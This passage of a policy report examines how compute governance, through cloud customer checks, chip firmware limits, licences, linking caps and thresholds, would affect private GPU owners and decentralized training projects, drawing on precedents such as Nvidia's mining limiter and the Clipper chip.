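People can also train models on GPUs they rent by the hour from a cloud company. A register of chip owners would list only the cloud company, so a government would need customer records to find out who was using the chips.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would first have had to ask every customer, including Americans, whether they were foreign. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

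The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025. The rescission removed the basis for the reports on training but not for the identity checks, which were based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

The US government has since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent American chips. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in datacenters that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The December defense bill would go further and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

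Under the 2024 proposal, if an American student had rented four GPUs for a weekend, the provider would have asked whether she was foreign but would not have had to report her training. A student in Brazil who rented the same GPUs would have had to prove his identity, and the provider would have kept his details on file, however small the job.

Both students would leave a record even without a government rule. A cloud company requires customers to have an account and a means of payment, and it bills by the hour, so it has a record of which GPUs each customer rented and for how long. Nobody has to keep a comparable record for a card that someone bought second-hand and runs at home.

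## Firmware that limits what an owner can run

Firmware can restrict what a chip does, whereas a register only records who has it. Firmware starts before any software the owner installs and controls what that software can do, so whoever decides which firmware a chip accepts keeps some control over the chip after the sale.

### Signed firmware and attestation

A manufacturer signs its firmware with a secret key and stores the matching public key in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. Each time the device starts, the chip uses the public key to check the signature. If the owner has changed even one character of the firmware, the check fails and the device doesn't start. O'Gara and colleagues point out that many personal computers already have this feature, called Secure Boot. It protects owners from malicious firmware, but it can also stop them from removing a limit the manufacturer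 built in.

Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware, which would pass a signature check because it is also genuine. The chip stores a version number that can only go up, and it rejects firmware with a lower number. Owners then have to keep any new restrictions along with the security repairs. Neither the signature check nor the version check requires observing the owner, since the chip does both internally and sends nothing.

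With remote attestation, the computer also reports what software it is running to an outside party. The hardware computes a hash of that software, signs it with a key the owner can't read, and sends it to whoever asked. The recipient compares the hash with a list of approved programs. The report doesn't reveal the owner's files.

The Center for a New American Security's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) lists everyday uses of such features. Apple keeps unauthorized apps off iPhones, Google checks its datacenter chips remotely, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's PC to prevent cheating. An owner couldn't opt out of a government rule as easily as a player can choose another game.

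### Licences that run out

An expiring licence gives the owner a fixed amount of use. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which the licence is a small signed file that sets how much work the chip may do, and a meter counts that work. When the count reaches the limit, the chip shuts down or slows down until the owner installs a new licence. Each licence includes the chip's ID, so the owner can't use it on other chips, and a number that rises with each renewal, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions on some of its chips.

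The meter could count energy, memory traffic or arithmetic. One design that O'Gara and colleagues discuss counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to track and relatively hard to falsify. Such a meter can work without identifying what the owner is running, but it would therefore count a game or a video edit as training. Counting only matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, would be more selective, but it would still count games that use small neural networks to sharpen the picture.

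A usage licence always involves some monitoring of the machine. The device has to measure its own use, and every renewal shows the issuer when a particular chip finished a known amount of work. Someone who plays games for 20 hours a week would renew a 100-hour licence about every five weeks. With a two-hour licence, she would renew ten times a week, and the issuer could tell roughly which evenings she spends at her computer.

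A generous licence would reveal much less. A top gaming card running continuously at half speed takes about a year to perform 10^22 FLOP, the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. A licence for that amount would last this player about eight years, probably longer than she would keep the card. But anyone who bought the card from her would depend on the same issuer. If the issuer closed down or refused to renew the licence, the card could stop working even though its owner had done nothing wrong.

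### Caps on linking

A cap on linking limits how many chips can work together. An owner can still run anything that fits on one chip, but training a model that needs thousands of chips becomes hard.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. They also describe an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip will exchange data with. Each chip enforces the cap by checking the cryptographic IDs of the chips connected to it, and a regulator could raise or lower the cap for a particular owner.

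The owner of a fixed set of chips doesn't have to report anything to anyone. Someone with a single machine could play games, write or fine-tune a model on it unobserved, and the cap would never affect her. With an adjustable cap, the regulator has to know how many chips an owner may link, but not what the chips are doing. Fixed sets are less convenient when a chip breaks, because the replacement has to be able to join the set. A chip that a hobbyist bought from a dismantled set might also not link to any others.

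Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, explain why such a cap should affect training much more than inference. During training, several copies of a model work on different data and have to share the changes they calculate for each parameter. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each copy has to share:

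671 × 10^9 × 2 = 1.34 × 10^12 bytes per step

If a step takes ten seconds and each copy both sends and receives this amount, the traffic is about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second. During inference, the copies have nothing to share, so the traffic consists mainly of questions and answers. For 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token, it comes to:

72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 × 10^6 bytes per second

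By this estimate, training needs almost 190,000 times as much traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tested smaller models on two servers with two A100 chips each and proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second between the servers.

| Work | Traffic between the servers (MB per second) | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,000 to 3,000 | Yes |
| Training that shares changes every 500 steps | Bursts of 150 to 200 | Yes, during bursts |
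| Generating images | Peaks of 0.7 | No |
| Generating text | About 0.01 | No |
| Loading a model before use | One brief spike | Yes |

Sharing changes less often reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, 10 terabytes would take 116 days to send and 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. The cap would therefore make ordinary training across the two servers impractical, but might only delay training that shares changes less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that better methods could evade the cap. They also acknowledge that it doesn't prevent small training runs inside a group of linked chips, but this weakness makes the cap attractive to private owners.

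A cap would be harder to apply to gaming cards, because most of them exchange data through the slot that connects them to the rest of the PC. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a delay to that kind of connection to stop people from using it to get around a cap. On a gaming PC, the delay could also slow down games. Limiting the computer's whole network connection would be worse, because at 1 megabyte per second a 50-gigabyte game would take 14 hours to download.

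The effect on hobbyists depends on where the cap applies. The two DGX Spark desktops described earlier trained a model with 896.5 million parameters. If the cap applied between them, they would need about half an hour to share one set of changes, which ordinary training requires at every step. A cap of sixteen linked chips would not affect them.

### Nvidia's mining limit and datacenter ban

The mining limit that Shavit cites as a precedent began with the RTX 3060, a gaming card that Nvidia released in February 2021. Cryptocurrency miners, who earn coins by running repetitive calculations, were buying up cards that gamers wanted. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's software would detect mining of Ethereum, then a popular choice among miners, and cut the mining speed by about half. The company also launched a separate range of processors for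 professional miners.

The limit relied on signed software. An Nvidia spokesman quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* said that a "secure handshake" between the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and the firmware prevented owners from removing it. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver wouldn't restore full speed.

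Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the complete limit. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. The driver had no expiry date, so Nvidia couldn't take it back from people who already had copies.

Nvidia later restored the limit and extended it to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling promised a label on the box and said the change wouldn't apply to cards people had already bought. Buyers could therefore decide before paying whether to accept the limit.

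By October 2022, the limit was mostly, if not entirely, ineffective, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). Nvidia removed it that month, after Ethereum had switched to a system that doesn't use mining. When PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti with the new driver, its mining speed rose from 75 to 103 million calculations per second. The test used Ethereum Classic, a separate currency with a nearly identical mining method, so the limit had also slowed work that wasn't its main target.

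A similar limit on AI training would be much harder to design. Ethereum mining followed one published method, while training takes many forms and shares most of its arithmetic with inference. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. An error like that might lead to a letter from the authorities under a monitoring system, whereas a built-in limit would suddenly slow down the owner's computer while she was editing a film. The limit's advantage is that it can work entirely on her own machine, without reporting her to anyone.

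Nvidia has also restricted its gaming cards by contract. The Register (2018) reported that the company had just added a ban on datacenter use to its software licence. Under the licence from NVIDIA, a buyer owns the card outright but has to accept the company's terms to run it with Nvidia's driver, which the company only licenses. The licence ends automatically if the buyer breaks those terms. The buyer also consents to the software collecting information about the computer, updating it and changing its settings.

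The licence makes an exception for blockchain processing, which includes the kind of mining Nvidia restricted three years later. Nvidia said it hadn't built these cards for datacenters, but according to DatacenterDynamics, many people thought it wanted customers to buy its more expensive chips. The ban doesn't require Nvidia to monitor anyone, though Nvidia can enforce it only when it learns of a violation. Ordinary home use is clearly allowed. But the licence never defines a datacenter, so someone with a rack of cards in a garage can't be sure whether the ban applies.

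### The Clipper chip

The White House proposed the Clipper chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while still letting officials with legal authorization listen. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how it worked. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent the call's temporary key in a packet that only the chip's own key could unlock. Investigators would combine the two halves, open the packet and decrypt the call.

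A panel of outside experts reviewed the secret encryption method and found no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking it. But in 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that the check on the packet was too weak to guarantee the government's access. People could have used the chip's strong encryption without leaving officials a way in.

By then the Clipper proposal was already deeply unpopular. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) report in *Doomed to Repeat History?* that only two of 320 responses to a government consultation were favourable and that 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip in a March 1994 poll. Computer companies worried about the cost to their business, and civil-liberties groups didn't trust the government with the keys. Only AT&T produced a full product based on the system, a telephone device that cost more than $1,000. The proposal was dead by 1996, according to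 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

Blaze thinks it would have failed even without the flaw, because a growing database of keys would have attracted attackers and people could increasingly encrypt their messages with software at almost no cost. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists other possible reasons the government gave up on holding keys, including legal challenges and disagreements with Congress, and notes that researchers have done little to establish how much each mattered.

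Cost would be less of an obstacle to restrictions on AI chips than it was to Clipper. People who disliked Clipper could use encryption software instead, but no software can replace a fast GPU. Few companies make these chips, so buyers might have to choose between a restricted new card and an older one. A limit on GPUs could therefore survive even if it were as unpopular as Clipper.

### Trusted computing and the owner override

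In the early 2000s, Microsoft and an industry group planned new security hardware for PCs, which they called trusted computing. In *Trusted Computing*, a paper for the EFF, Schoen (2003) welcomed some of it, such as safer storage for passwords and encryption keys, but objected mainly to remote attestation, because it could treat the owner as "just another attacker".

Some banks' websites, for example, required Microsoft's browser, but customers could set another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's. With attestation, the bank could detect this and refuse to serve them. Supporters replied that nobody had to provide an attestation. Schoen answered that people who needed the service would face enormous pressure to provide one. Schoen (2003) made the same point about Intel's plans in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, warning that even optional features could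 reduce owners' control.

Schoen proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner who was physically at her computer make its security chip sign a report with any contents she chose. A virus or a remote hacker couldn't do this, so the report would still reveal changes made without her knowledge. But no outsider could use the report to force her to run particular software. CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post on a Princeton University blog, said the override would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security benefits. Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies in the industry group resisted the idea.

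An unrestricted override would defeat the verification of AI training. Verification is meant to check the owner, who might be a company with a strong motive to lie. If the company could make its chips report that they had been idle, those reports would be no more reliable than the company's own claims. Schoen accepted this kind of drawback, acknowledging that with an override, people couldn't trust a remote computer without also trusting its owner. A usage licence also wouldn't work if an override let the owner falsify the meter.

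A more limited override might work. A government could require truthful reports from large clusters and allow an override on all other hardware. Manufacturers would then have to build either two kinds of device or one that could recognize when it was part of a large cluster.

A cap on linking chips would fit better with an owner's override. The chips enforce the cap themselves, so the authorities don't need a report from a single home computer. Its owner could falsify a report or refuse to make one without weakening the cap. She couldn't be allowed to override the cap itself, though, so some of the firmware would remain outside her control. The law would also have to protect her right to refuse to report, which Shavit's scheme for datacenter chips does not do.

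### A target for attackers

In NVIDIA's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's security chief warns that built-in controls would give attackers a target, and cites the Clipper chip as a precedent. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA's GPUs are used in MRI machines and air-traffic radar, so an attack could be dangerous well beyond AI.

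Outsiders could abuse firmware limits even though Nvidia itself has a commercial interest in selling unrestricted chips. Someone who stole the key for signing firmware might be able to install malicious versions on every chip that accepts that key. An attacker could also take a licence server offline and wait for customers' licences to run out. A private owner, unlike a datacenter, has no staff to deal with such problems and would probably just find that her card had stopped working.

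CNAS replies that governments can regulate chips without secret monitoring or insecure back doors. It proposes that users prove specific claims about their work and that the most powerful datacenter chips require a renewable licence. This answers the charge of secrecy well, but even a publicly known licence would let an outside party stop a chip.

Publishing the design would let independent researchers look for flaws before manufacturers built it into millions of chips. Blaze had to work out parts of the Clipper system by experiment because the details were classified. But publication wouldn't fully reassure owners because, as Schoen pointed out, they can't easily check that a finished chip matches its published design.

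Another reply is to enforce the rules locally, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes. If nobody could change a chip's rules from outside, attackers would have no remote control system to take over. But a government couldn't relax an outdated limit either, and the manufacturer couldn't repair a faulty one. A limit designed for the AI models of 2026 might still restrict a card ten years later.

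Most researchers in this field would restrict only datacenter products. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them needn't affect many other devices. CNAS agrees that the controls belong mainly on datacenter chips, but says limited versions may be useful on consumer GPUs if export controls are extended to those GPUs, as they already were to the RTX 4090.

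*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends keeping the distinction between datacenter and consumer GPUs "for now". It identifies no technical definition that manufacturers couldn't design around. This protects owners of gaming cards, but only until someone finds such a definition.

### From proposals to prototypes

Signed firmware and attestation are already common, but usage licences and linking caps for AI chips are much less developed. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make its design secure enough. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described research on hardware licences for AI as "nascent". They noted that the H100 could encrypt data sent to the rest of the computer, but would probably need extra hardware to protect its fast links to other chips. A policy proposal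 on rebuilding.tech recommends fixed sets and expiring licences for exported chips, but says some mechanisms may take years to develop.

By July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin had a working prototype of a linking cap. It ran as ordinary software on the machines it was supposed to restrict, and they described it as "trivially spoofable". They reported that another group, Amodo, had built a version that used separate network processors.

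O'Gara and colleagues warn that changes to chip designs could take several years to reach production, while companies keep making large numbers of chips without them. They therefore favour methods that can be added to existing chips through firmware or driver updates. Such updates could also reach gaming cards that people already own. Nvidia chose not to restrict those cards when it extended its mining limit in 2021.

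## Why smaller and scattered machines come under pressure

Two developments are weakening the case for leaving small machines unmonitored. Developers have learned to train a single model on machines in many places, linked by ordinary internet connections. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling every year, so the owner of a workstation that is exempt today will be able to train a more capable model on it next year.

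### Training with rare exchanges

Machines that train one model together normally share their changes to the parameters after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows why this fails over home broadband. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Sending and receiving one set of changes, at 32 bits each, would take:

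2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek-V3's training took roughly 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would last more than 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges rare. All the machines start with the same weights. Each then trains alone for a set number of local steps and ends up with slightly different weights. The software works out how far each machine has moved from the shared starting point, averages those differences and applies the average to the shared copy. In its simplest form:

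new shared weights = old shared weights − α × average of (old shared weights − each machine's weights)

The number α controls how far the shared copy moves. If α is 1, the new shared copy is the average of all the machines' weights. Every machine downloads the new copy, and the next round begins.

The DiLoCo researchers could run 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. That would cut the 5,000 years to about eleven, which is still far too long, so developers also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so each block of 4,096 needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The software saves most of what it leaves out and adds it to the next round. In theory, this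 compression would reduce the eleven years to about four weeks, though the Covenant-72B run exchanged updates every 30 steps, not every 500.

These methods reduce quality. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing as a datacenter to get the same result. Google is still working on the approach, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent version.

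DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 72 billion parameters needs 144 gigabytes, over four times the memory of a top gaming card, and training needs more on top of that. The company Pluralis avoids this by dividing the model into stages of a few layers each. Each participant holds one stage, receives the previous stage's output and sends its own output to the next. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin calculates that one such output from a 7.5-billion-parameter model would take about five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Pluralis trains its models so that these outputs can be compressed a hundredfold, cutting the time to about a twentieth of a second.

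### Home computers and rented servers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own datacenters from communities that train over the internet without central control. Companies do this partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the example of finding five gigawatts at a single site. The companies' datacenters are large enough to monitor individually, so the pressure on the exemption for private owners comes from the community projects.

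The table shows four of these projects. The FLOP figures for Node0 and Covenant-72B come from multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The last column compares each run with 10^26 FLOP, which the largest runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

| Run | Parameters | FLOP | Participants | Hardware | Below 10^26 FLOP by |
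|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at once | Eight H100s each | 1,700 times |
| Node0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 GPUs | Consumer-grade cards | 61,000 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, up to 20 at once | Eight or more B200s each | 210 times |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 machines, about 60 at once | Gaming, workstation and some datacenter cards | 3,200 times |

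The largest runs used datacenter chips. Prime Intellect chose the hardware for INTELLECT-1, and Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that people could contribute only by renting H100s through the company's platform. Covenant-72B let anyone join, but expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia datacenter chip. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so a single participant would already have had a covered cluster under MIRI's draft treaty. The model scored about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the conventional way and released in 2023.

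Pluralis-8B came closer to using home computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it and is unrelated to the archive of AI laws of the same name. The training run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and was 63 percent as efficient as training on H100s in one place. Of the contributed machines, 55 percent had gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or 5090. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a datacenter chip that was the most common type by the end. Pluralis also ran more than 40 machines of its own and kept the first and last stages of the model entirely on them.

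Even the machines with gaming cards were rarely ordinary gaming PCs. Pluralis required 80 gigabytes of main memory, several times what most home computers have, and the median machine had 504 gigabytes. Many were probably servers that contributors had rented. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says that its runs combine home GPUs with cloud machines and small operators who rent out hardware. It also lists a 13-billion-parameter run from September 2026, but this was a test of the system that used only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Some hobby projects are smaller still, such as CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, an untrained model with 657 million parameters published for volunteers to train together.

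There is plenty of interest in joining training runs, at least on a small scale. Computers at 612 internet addresses tried to join the Pluralis-8B run, and two-thirds of them never got in, mostly because it was full.

Pluralis-8B used three times the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft would require approval and monitoring. No single volunteer came near that threshold, since a gaming card running for all 40 days could have contributed only a few percent of the total. Each volunteer also held only one stage of the model, so none could have produced a transcript of the whole run if Shavit's inspectors had asked for it.

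### The distance to the frontier

When Epoch AI reviewed the field in December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models. Their computing had been growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the projects would struggle to gather enough hardware. The 2026 runs in the table support that doubt, since even the largest, Covenant-72B, falls within the range Epoch AI gave for 2025.

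The best guide to what home computers could do together is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of 2,500 H100s, while Epoch AI puts the largest datacenters at about 300,000. Over 100 days, a network like that could perform:

2.43 × 10^18 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This would be a fifth of California's threshold and twice the EU's. It would also be 20 times the limit above which MIRI's draft would ban training, so a popular volunteer project could break a strict treaty while remaining well short of the frontier. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit how far governments can regulate models by watching large datacenters.

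Some developers who train on scattered machines want to avoid detection, and Rahman concludes that monitoring rules have to account for developers who deliberately split up their hardware.

Home computers can also contribute to a training run without doing anything that an observer would recognize as training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that scored best. Producing the attempts is inference, so it needs little communication between machines. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines producing attempts did four times as much computing as those doing the training. The company ran its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a similar system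 in which Macs on home internet connections work with one datacenter GPU. Each Mac's owner is taking part in a training run, but power or memory readings from the Mac should show only inference.

### How fast the threshold would have to fall

MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is meant to keep unmonitored owners below a certain level of capability. If the computing needed for that level falls by a factor r each year, the limit has to fall at the same rate:

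limit after t years = 16 ÷ r^t

If the limit fell threefold each year, which is MIRI's figure, it would be 5.3 H100s after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. A top gaming card is equivalent to about a third of an H100, so a hobbyist's rig with eight cards would exceed the limit during the second year, and a desktop with two would exceed it by the end of the third.

The reporting threshold for training runs would fall too, from 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP in three years. A gaming card that now takes a year of continuous work to reach the threshold would then take about two weeks, so a hobbyist could easily cross it unintentionally.

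The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 6.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with an estimate of 3.2-fold a year, based on the price of running open models and adjusted for better hardware. The two methods measure different things, so their agreement is somewhat reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, but it cites a 2024 study and doesn't add much independent evidence.

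Estimates based on benchmark scores are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared older models with newer ones that matched them using less training, and found that the training needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year. Individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also describes tenfold or more as possible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found rates of 16- to 60-fold, and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

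A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* found such numbers reasonable for the fall in computing needed to reach a given benchmark score, but thought they overstated progress in algorithms. One reason for the difference is that a small model can be trained on the answers of a larger one, and its FLOP count leaves out the computing that went into the larger model. The higher rate may still be the relevant one for a regulator, because somebody at home can use a published model as a teacher. That rate would probably fall if a treaty stopped developers from training better teachers.

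The table applies several rates to the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until one top gaming card exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 8.9 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 1.7 years |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 1.3 years |

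The last column assumes that gaming cards don't improve. If they became 1.4 times faster each year, roughly the pace of Moore's law, the 3.5 years would shrink to 2.7.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives one good reason to expect slower progress on small machines. It finds that most of the measured gains come from a few changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. The biggest was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Over ten years, the total gain was about 22,000-fold by the usual estimate, but perhaps only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a method that saves half the computing at 10^15 FLOP and 99.9 percent at 10^25.

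This helps private owners less than it might seem to. A gaming card performs 10^16 FLOP in about half a minute, so "small" in that study means far less than an ordinary home computer can do. MIRI's thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are much closer to the scale at which the gains were large. Still, the finding suggests that a regulator shouldn't assume a threefold fall will continue indefinitely as the thresholds get smaller.

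### What already fits on a desktop

Some uses of AI don't have to wait for better algorithms. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, takes roughly:

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

A top gaming card can do this in under an hour if the owner saves memory by training only a small set of added parameters. The job is about 20,000 times smaller than the smallest one MIRI's draft would require her to report.

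Owners can also run models far larger than any they could train. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B, a model it released for anyone to download. That is five times the threshold above which they propose to ban new training. At four bits per parameter, the model's 120 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one DGX Spark desktop. Running such models is also getting easier. *Do we really need big data centers for AI?* (2025), from the Swiss technical university EPFL, announced software that lets people use downloaded models on their own machines without a cloud service. A limit on home training, however low, wouldn't stop owners from running these models.

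### Lowering the threshold

The obvious response to falling requirements is to lower the threshold with them. The burden on private users would then grow each year, and people who had bought exempt equipment would lose the exemption without changing anything. After three years of reductions at MIRI's rate, the draft's rule on covered clusters might force the owner of a two-card desktop to send it to a datacenter.

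The limit could also need lowering before the rules take effect. In its post on thresholds, MIRI imagines that its agreement might take effect in one or two years. To hold capability at today's level, the limit would then have to start at 5.3 H100-equivalents after one year or 1.8 after two, rather than 16. Instead of lowering the limit, MIRI accepts that models trained at the threshold will be more capable by then, and with that some of the risk.

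Inspections couldn't keep up with a lower threshold. In Shavit's formula, the number of visits is inversely proportional to the size of the run. Catching runs of 10^22 FLOP would take 76 million visits a year for 10 million chips. Catching runs of 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP would take about two billion, or more than 200 for each chip. The rule would apply to a large number of people, but the government could enforce it against very few of them, perhaps mostly those who reported themselves.

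A higher starting limit would give private owners more time. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, one starting at 1,600 H100s, which would match California's threshold, would take nearly eight years to reach a single gaming card. A commenter on MIRI's post said that its thresholds are far below those in existing law and might meet resistance for that reason. MIRI replied that it had focused on safety more than on political feasibility. The added time for private owners is a further, practical argument for the higher limit.

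Even a threshold that fell on schedule would do nothing about models that people had already downloaded.

### Restricting research instead of owners

MIRI's draft is meant to keep the threshold from falling by slowing the research that would force it down. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. DiLoCo and its successors seem to fall into the second group, since they make large datacenters less necessary. For training runs big enough to need monitoring, inspectors would keep a list of permitted algorithms, and using any algorithm invented after the agreement began would be a violation.

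The restrictions could protect owners for a long time. If they cut the yearly fall from threefold to 1.2-fold, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would take about 21 years to drop to the level of a top gaming card, instead of three and a half. Nobody knows whether the restrictions would have that much effect, but the calculation shows why MIRI relies on them.

The burden would move to researchers, including some who work at home with a single graphics card. Universities and companies would have to decide which projects were allowed, and some useful research would stop because it makes training more efficient, and so makes AI cheaper for everyone else. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, but efficiency is a goal in most of the field.

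Enforcement would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. That could work in a laboratory with hundreds of employees, where someone is likely to know about a secret project. But a person working alone has no colleagues who could report her. To check whether she was doing forbidden research, the authorities would have to search her private computer for files, messages or the programs she ran, even though the policy was supposed to leave that computer alone.

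The finding that algorithms behave differently at different scales makes this less of a problem than it seems. If the most valuable improvements show their full effect only in large runs, a researcher with one gaming card can't easily tell which of her ideas matter. She would need to test them on bigger clusters, which inspectors already monitor. Limits on hardware would then partly substitute for limits on research, and governments would have less reason to police people at home.

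AI systems' growing ability to do research themselves poses a greater difficulty. MIRI acknowledges that the restrictions would be harder to verify if many people had models capable of AI research. It also calls its lower threshold a gamble that illicit research won't make superintelligence possible with 10^22 FLOP. Restrictions also wouldn't remove methods that researchers have already published. The code for Agora and the finished weights of Covenant-72B are both public.

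### Watching networks, sellers and organizers

Shavit's idea of regulating fast network switches would barely affect private users, because nobody needs them at home. But low-communication training doesn't need them either. Lidin and colleagues reported that participants could spend 94.5 percent of the time computing with internet connections of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Many households can already buy connections that fast.

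To find this kind of training on the network, a government would have to monitor ordinary internet traffic. Providers could watch for regular large transfers, but online backups and video work produce those too, and encryption hides what is in them. Every customer would lose some privacy so that the authorities could look for the few who train models this way. This seems the worst trade-off of all the options for private users.

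Monitoring sellers is less intrusive, since a shop learns only what someone bought. It would help find a company buying thousands of cards, but it would miss the cards people already own, and a volunteer network whose members each buy one card would look the same as ordinary retail trade. Rahman's list of countermeasures includes tracking chips, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers. The last two are aimed at organizations with money and staff, so they could uncover a large hidden project without requiring anything from someone with a gaming PC.

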